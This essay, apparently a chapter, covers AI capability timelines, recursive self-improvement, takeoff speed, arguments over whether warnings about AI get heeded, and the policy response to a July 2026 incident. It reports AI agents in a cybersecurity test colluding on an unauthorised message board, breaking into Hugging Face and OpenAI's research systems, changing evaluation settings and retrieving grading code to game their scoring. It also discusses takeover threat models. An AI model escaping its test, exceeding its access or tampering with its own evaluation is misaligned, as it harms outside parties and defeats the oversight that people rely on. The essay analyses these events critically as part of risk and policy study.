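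The time horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also have better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

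*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues for METR, November 2026) updated these measurements with new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

We extrapolate by counting the doublings between 27 hours and a longer task, then multiplying by 3.6 months. For example, a working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. The last column uses a slower pace of two doublings a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the pace from 2019 to 2025 was slightly slower than that.

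| Task length | Doublings needed | Time at the current pace | Date reached | Time at two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | January 2027 | 3 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | September 2027 | 16 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | Autumn 2028 | 37 months |

Errors in the starting figure matter less than errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the variation between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the current pace would shift each date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, though testing one possible bias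 would require more data from METR.

The main assumption is that the pace will hold for another 22 months. METR has found that an exponential curve fits past progress well and has seen no sign of growth slowing. But companies have been spending more each year on chips and on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. They can't increase that spending at the same rate forever. The companies' unreleased models may be months ahead of those in the table.

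Each doubling of task length also need not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For longer tasks, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which mildly supports the extrapolation. But the data don't cover tasks that take a person a year, and measuring those directly would mean paying people to spend a year on each one. Cotra noted that even at a horizon of 12 hours, there were few long tasks and their human times were often guesses. METR's range for a model at that level was 5.3 to 66 hours.

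### Why a time horizon is not a date for losing control

AI companies can most easily train their models to do software tasks with checkable answers. Most jobs also involve other people, knowledge of what happened last month, and goals that nobody has written down. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who start without that knowledge. It has also found that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

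METR's November update included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and at designing tests the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

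*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that there is an enormous gap between forecasts based on METR's chart and figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. It compares the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. An extrapolation for September 2026 put this at 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal figures are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

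These numbers probably make AI look weaker than it is. Some requests at work are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out. If a quarter of requests of every length were like that, even a perfect worker could never succeed 80% of the time, so its horizon by this measure would be zero. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Impossible requests explain that less easily, unless staff started asking for harder things.

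Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to automate AI research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough even for coding alone. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon needed for coding from three years to one because a new model impressed him. At today's pace, AI would reach a one-year horizon almost six months before a three-year one.

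Whether people lose control of AI depends on more than its ability. An AI that could do a year's work might cause no harm if it were obedient and well guarded. Less able agents might still cause a lot of trouble, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The projected arrival of AI that can do a year's work in autumn 2028 is a reason to expect that software work, at least, could change very quickly over the next two years, but it is not a deadline, and it doesn't mean that AI will be safe until then.

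### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Recursive self-improvement could bring all these dates forward. An advance that needs 24 months of research at the old pace would take 12 months if AI doubled the pace, and about nine months if the pace started at double and then doubled again over each year. METR's 3.6 months already includes whatever help AI had given by November, so only further acceleration would shorten the times in the table.

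Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the main figures. Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into one score. That score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times.

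METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI was adding about 0.7 to a pace that used to be 1, and other causes were adding 0.2. METR thought that growth in computing power for training could not explain the acceleration, but readers can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

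Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that the acceleration may also be limited to some abilities. It found acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, two fields where companies have worked hard and computers can check the answers.

Google's evidence is harder to interpret. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who by then led Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

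The two statements may both be true. Kavukcuoglu was explaining a faster launch schedule as well as better models, and Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. A company can release models more often without its best model improving faster over the year. AI could also be a major factor in keeping progress steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed as easy ideas ran out. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own. The head of a company in a race also has reasons to make its progress sound impressive.

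AI is very probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, mostly in work that a computer can check. A doubling of the overall pace is plausible, but the claim is based on one company's tests and on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Amodei says the same thing is happening across the industry, but that is less certain.

### What forecasters expected in November 2026

METR's findings at Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They reason from METR's figures that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and stresses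 that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano predicts very rapid AI progress, with a takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the scoring. In a public lecture the same month, he made a stronger claim about a longer period, that there is a high risk of takeover within three years.

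Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade or more away. On 13 November he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Erdil has argued since at least 2025 that research needs both ideas and computing power for experiments, so adding AI researchers helps less than one might think. Even so, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

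| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover becomes possible | Between May and November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

These forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are forecasting different events. AI might match human AI researchers in 2028 and still take until 2040 to automate everything else, especially physical work. But some of the disagreement is real, since Erdil thinks an explosion before 2029 is unlikely, while Lifland and colleagues think its main ingredient will probably exist in 2027.

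A response that began in November 2026 and took two to ten years would finish between late 2028 and late 2036. That would be too late for the 2027 dates but in time for Erdil's median. It would meet Patel's date only if it were fairly quick. However, the response may not have begun.

The record of past forecasts is a reason to take the early dates seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen months. If the same rule applied to Amodei's botnet warning, the danger would begin between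 spring 2027 and autumn 2029.

Eighteen months is a short record, however, and forecasters who were right about mathematics and coding could still be wrong about judgment or about AI escaping control. Individual forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. Twelve weeks later, the whole group thought 2027 likely. It is reasonable to revise a forecast in light of new evidence, but a date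 that one report can move by a year or more could easily move again.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in about a year. Other people expect this transition to take decades, or never to happen.

How long people have to respond depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, and modest disagreements about this effect lead to very different estimates. Suppose far superhuman AI is ten improvements away and the first takes a year. If each improvement takes as long as the last, all ten take ten years. If each takes 20% less time than the one before, they take about four and a half years. If each takes 20% longer, because the easier ideas are found first, they take about 26 years.

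Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, divides the feedback into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large increase in useful labour. He also became slightly more confident about the last stage, because research effort had produced a little more progress than he expected.

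An explosion could fail at the middle stage, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace without a shortage of chips rules out the strongest versions of this objection. A shortage could still appear later, and some new methods may work only on larger computers than anyone has yet built. So he became much more confident that research will be automated early, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow, which he calls "far from inevitable".

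*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains why the change could be abrupt even if nobody builds a single all-powerful AI. They estimated that human research effort was growing by less than 5% a year, while AI's was growing more than 500 times as fast, or about 25-fold a year. Suppose AI contributes 1 unit of effort and people contribute 100. A year later AI contributes 25 and people 105, and many could still regard AI as a helpful tool. After another year AI contributes 625 and people 110. AI's contribution could therefore go from minor to dominant within two years, although a shortage of chips would slow this growth, and research effort is not the same as progress.

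MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological change happening in a decade, while people think and hold meetings no faster than before. At that rate, a response that took 13 years, as the Montreal Protocol did, would span 130 years of technological change at the old pace. New weapons and new ways to seize power could arrive before governments had dealt with the previous ones. Slow adoption of AI across the economy might lessen this problem, but research inside AI companies could speed up even if adoption elsewhere were slow.

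MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the reply that people could leave these problems to advanced AI, which would be better at solving them. They argue that this won't always work, because people will have to make some decisions before such AI exists or before anyone has reason to trust it. For example, a country could use early AI to entrench its rulers, and later AI would then serve those rulers.

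Takeoff speed can matter more than the arrival date if people wait for human-level AI before they respond. In one hypothetical scenario, human-level AI arrives in two years and becomes far superhuman five years later. In a second, it arrives in six years and becomes far superhuman six months later. The total time is about the same, at seven years in the first and six and a half in the second. If redirecting AI takes three years and people start when human-level AI arrives, they finish two years before AI becomes far superhuman in the first scenario and two and a half years after in the second. If they start now, they finish at least three years before that point in both.

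## Will warnings about AI come early enough, and will they be acted on?

Many of the corrections described so far sped up after something frightened people. The fallout from Bravo, the hole in the ozone layer and the accident at Fukushima each made a danger hard to deny. Starting to correct the course of AI early may depend on an alarming event happening while a correction can still work, and on what people do in the months afterwards.

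### The argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room. About 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of the eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

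If three students had each behaved as they would alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). But someone reported it in only three groups in eight. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so each student tries to seem calm while watching others who are doing the same.

A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks people who hesitate are really unsure what the others will think of them, but mistake this for being unsure whether there is a fire.

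For AGI, he expects smoke but no alarm, because someone can always explain a sign away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier to mechanise than they had thought. This will tend to happen with each new feat, because the impressive tasks that AI manages first are those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on his argument, gives the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but there was no such agreement.

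Experts may not give early warning either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he produced one three years later. These were the people closest to success, and anyone outside the leading project knew less. Yudkowsky also describes a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. When he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years, they were silent at first, and then two of them answered tentatively.

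His gloomiest claim is what he calls the law of continued failure. He argues that a country careless enough to protect all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored unencrypted won't become competent after thieves expose a hundred million of them. By the same reasoning, governments that ignored earlier signs about AI would also mishandle the next one.

This is too strong as a law. Scientists overlooked the ozone loss over Antarctica for years, yet governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the British announced the loss. Yudkowsky allows an exception for institutions that are already doing most things right, and the ozone negotiators might qualify, because they had signed a framework treaty two months before the announcement. But this exception makes it hard to know in advance which institutions the law covers.

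He also offers a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They can imagine that everyone else shares their current estimate of the danger and thinks it is right to act. If they would act then, uncertainty about AI is not what is stopping them.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, agrees with about half of this. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), she doubts that alarms are how people escape danger, even fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. An evacuation expert Grace quotes says diners could see the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish their meals.

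Grace thinks that people usually work out whether to be afraid by talking to each other. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says yes, and a third gets up to look. Their concern rises or falls with each exchange. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it, so no single event has to convince everybody. A person who speaks up early bears the embarrassment and makes it easier for the next person to speak.

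In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how much can depend on those first few people. Suppose that ten people are in a smoky room, and each will leave once a certain number of others have left. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first person walks out, the second follows, and eventually all ten are outside. But if the second person needs to see two others leave instead of one, the first person walks out and nobody follows. A survey would find almost no difference in how worried the two groups are. So a lack of response to warnings about AI would not prove that concern is low, because even widespread concern may not lead people to act.

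Grace also questions whether the people in groups were making a mistake. Three people have more information than one, and perhaps people on their own overreact. Most of those who stayed in the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Several thought it was smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Fear is also not always embarrassing. Once a worry becomes associated with one political side, people on that side are embarrassed not to express it, while people on the other side are embarrassed to do so. This attracts supporters quickly but makes general agreement harder to reach.

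Grace and Yudkowsky disagree less about timing than they seem to. Grace suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late, though she is more worried than most people. They differ more on what to do about it. She suggests building alarms in advance by choosing measurable signs, persuading respected authorities to say what those signs mean, and settling which precautions should follow. METR's time horizons are one such sign, but the rival companies and their governments have not agreed on what they will do when the horizon reaches a month or a year.

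### How a warning shot can fail

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. An example would be an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. This differs from a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, which would be a signal that AGI was close and that it was socially acceptable to act.

There may not be a warning shot. It would require an AI capable enough to frighten people but not capable enough to succeed, and an AI that was good at planning would wait until it could succeed. Warning shots are therefore more likely to come from impulsive or clumsy systems. The faster AI improves, the less time there is between the first frightening system and the first unstoppable one.

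People can also misread a warning shot when it comes. If an AI breaks into a computer during a test of its hacking skills, people could describe it as out of control or as too good at its job. Both descriptions fit the facts well enough for people to pick the one they prefer.

Repetition makes this worse. Many of the people whose posts Grace collected ignored fire alarms because the alarms went off so often. With AI, someone might think it equally likely that break-ins by AI systems are basically harmless or that each has a 10% chance of causing serious damage. After ten break-ins without serious damage, the probability of the dangerous explanation falls from 50% to about 26%. That would be sensible if the AI stayed the same, but if each break-in involves a more capable system than the last, the first ten are poor evidence about the eleventh.

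People may also blame the company involved, and its rivals can then go on using similar methods in the belief that they would have managed better. The blame may still be fair, and it may make that company more careful.

Finally, people may fix the visible problem but not its cause. Suppose AI agents escape from a test because training taught them to get high scores by any means. Making the test more secure would prevent the next escape, but the agents would still seek high scores by any means, and their developers would have one fewer way of noticing.

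### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, on 19 July five agents also got into the company's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved its private grading code.

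Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, which Amodei thinks makes the incident too easy to dismiss. In his account, the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He fears a swarm that is just as badly aligned and much more capable. METR's finding about motive fits Christiano's worry that training teaches AI to game its scoring, although a single incident can't show how common the problem is.

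OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". It was a good one by most standards, because it happened in the real world, involved a leading company and did little harm, and outside investigators explained it within weeks. So what followed is a fair test of how people respond to a warning about AI. The table counts from 19 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Meta has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting an incident | Under 3 weeks |
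| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | 5 weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing, and heads of rival companies agree within a day | 8 weeks |
| 14 September | President Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | 8 weeks |
| September | Two members of Congress introduce a bill to ban superintelligence | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Second half of September | Trump hosts Xi Jinping, and the White House takes steps towards an incident hotline with China | 8 to 10 weeks |
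| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 10 weeks |
| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | 11 weeks |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 17 weeks |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes principles for federal law and reveals a training delay | 19 weeks |

### From the first reports to the calls for restraint

Other companies soon reported incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a test in which a model had gone beyond its intended limits. These reports made it harder to treat the July break-in as one company's blunder. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

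His essay of 12 September was the kind of early move that Grace describes. The head of a leading company said in public that the whole industry should slow down, and his rivals agreed within a day. Many of them had probably been worried for some time. They could have said so earlier, and perhaps they needed somebody else to go first. (They also had commercial motives, discussed earlier.)

The events of September 2026 fit Yudkowsky's essay less well. He expected that even when AGI was almost complete, the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about it. He also predicted that any general panic would come from something irrelevant, such as a Hollywood film, and would concern fairly trivial dangers. In September 2026, the heads of research groups were leading the warnings, and they were responding to a real incident and a real acceleration in AI research.

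He was right, though, to expect that people would still disagree about how close the danger is. The late sceptics he imagined would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and the disagreement continues. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, the Associated Press reported Trump's "hoax" remark. By late September, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) was describing Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". Worry about AI was becoming a sign of political allegiance, as Grace had thought such worries often do.

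The split was not complete. Trump invited Amodei to the White House and got his signature two weeks after the "hoax" remark.

### Talks with China

On 14 September the Atlantic Council, an American foreign policy think tank, reported that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's upcoming meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The headline of its *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues "Don't count them out either", and this has held up well so far. Xi's state visit brought no agreement to slow down, but it led the White House to take steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote.

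A hotline could shorten the recognition lag. If AI agents built in one country attacked computers in the other, officials could quickly learn that it was an accident and avoid treating it as an act of war. A hotline doesn't limit what either side builds, but hotlines have come before limits in the past. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first one in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the nuclear test ban less than seven weeks later. However, they had already spent years negotiating the test ban, whereas there was no draft treaty on AI.

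### The terms of the White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for all AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the others use.

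Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
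| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems they find |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company fixes the problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to Mascellino, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

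The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It would be harder to keep such warnings from a board committee that hears directly from the safety team and outside auditors. The first layer is also clearly about the events of the summer.

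However, the auditors report to the company's own board, whose members have the same reasons to keep up with rivals as its executives do. Companies face no penalty for failing to comply, and in the assessment cited earlier, they had carried out an average of 53% of their previous voluntary promises to the White House. A company could also put all four layers in place without slowing down. The accord is therefore aimed at roughly the right thing if the danger comes from unsafe procedures, but it leaves most of the danger unaddressed if, as Amodei argued in September, the problem is that capability is growing faster than anyone's ability to make it safe.

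Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as a success, saying the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu, writing for the news site Axios, saw it as Washington's decision to let the industry regulate itself in response to the summer's safety failures.

### October to December

On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge. It could help officials understand the problem and prepare a decision, but creating it did not decide how fast AI should advance. Trump's position was unclear. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign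 leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use. By November Casar was prioritising a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This is a sensible retreat if the aim is a law that can pass, and it is also closer to what the company heads had said they feared.

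The states have done more. California already requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit could also influence other AI companies, since any of them might be sued next. But it will probably take years, and damages are a weak deterrent against a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient on its own. Amodei agrees and wants regulation as well.

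In 2025 some politicians tried to stop the states from regulating AI, without putting any federal law in place, and the argument over such "preemption" continues. A federal law passed in response to the July break-in could weaken the country's rules if it replaced strict state laws with a lenient national one. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum rules that the states can add to. Mowshowitz would accept preemption on ordinary matters such as deepfakes, but not for frontier models.

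Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that the company is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses certain new models in its capabilities research. Amodei said the six-week training delay was a precaution, not a response to any security incident.

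Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but objects to the theory behind it. Amodei holds that careful companies can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz thinks he asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is wrong, even the boldest proposed response may be aimed at the wrong thing. Better safeguards would be enough if today's methods of making AI safe could work with sufficient care and time, but if they can't, careful companies would reach the same danger a little later.

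### How long each step took

People recognized the problem quickly. An independent account of what had gone wrong came out within five weeks of 19 July, and after eight weeks the heads of the leading companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. A voluntary agreement took ten weeks.

However, these figures look shorter because the count starts late. The ten weeks measure how fast people made promises once the problem was public and embarrassing. If OpenAI's executives had usable internal warnings months before the break-ins, the recognition lag was months longer, and most of it came before the public knew anything. Counting from the first warnings about AI in general would add decades.

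No binding federal or international limit on the pace of AI development seems to have been in force by early December. Amodei was still outlining a federal law on 30 November, the proposed ban had not passed, the accord was voluntary, and the talks with China had led only to steps towards a hotline. The EU's AI Act binds makers of general-purpose models, but it governs how they assess and manage risks, not how fast capability may grow. So after 20 weeks, the decision lag for a binding limit had not ended.

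### Quick response, or alarm without redirection?

This was a fast start by historical standards. Germany's parliament voted to close the country's reactors three months after Fukushima, and biologists proposed their moratorium 13 months after asking for advice on recombinant DNA. It is unusual for six AI companies, some of them bitter rivals, to sign anything together within ten weeks of an accident that hurt nobody.

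The early steps also make later ones easier. If outside evaluators are already working inside companies when the next incident happens, they can report it sooner. Draft legislation gives politicians something to pass in a crisis, much as years of preparation allowed the test ban negotiators to finish in eleven days. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. In the model of veto players, opinion can move a long way before any law changes.

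But the accord of 29 September stopped nothing, whereas Germany's vote closed reactors and the biologists stopped doing experiments. On the day of the signing, Basu reports, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's training delay, the one visible slowdown, probably puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), published in mid-September, referred in its summary to "new commitments" from the company leaders. Eleven weeks later, hardly any of those commitments had reduced development.

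So far the second reading fits the evidence better. People recognised the problem and promised to behave responsibly, but the race continued in the same direction. This does not show that redirection has failed, because 20 weeks is a short time for any law. In Granovetter's terms, the first few people have acted, but the president, most of Congress and, as far as anyone can tell, the government of China, among others, have not.

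Even if the process needs only a little longer, there may not be enough time. In September, Amodei thought a swarm able to take over the internet could exist within 6 to 12 months, or roughly 8 to 14 months after the July break-in. By early December, four and a half months had passed since the break-in. The test ban came more than nine months after the missile crisis, even though the technical groundwork was already done. At that pace, a response to the break-in would produce an agreement around the beginning of May 2027, which is within Amodei's range, and the agreement would still have to take effect.

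## Does slow adoption of AI give society more time?

Inertia has so far been an obstacle to redirecting AI. But organisations that are slow to change course are also slow to adopt new technology, which may delay the harm from AI as well as efforts to redirect it.

Slow adoption limits the damage from a faulty AI even if people take just as long to respond. Suppose hospitals start using an AI with a fault that takes three years to notice and five more to correct. If another 3% of hospitals adopt it each year, 24% will be using it when the correction arrives. If every hospital adopts it within two years, they will all have used the faulty version for at least six years by then.

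### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest effects will take decades. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

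They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns these methods into products, such as an agent that writes software. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion happens as work, law and habits reorganise around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up adoption or diffusion.

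AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. For example, American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't spotted the illness yet. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation give hospitals reasons to adopt AI slowly after errors like this.

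Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. If so, buyers, regulators, courts and employers have many chances to step in, and the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less.

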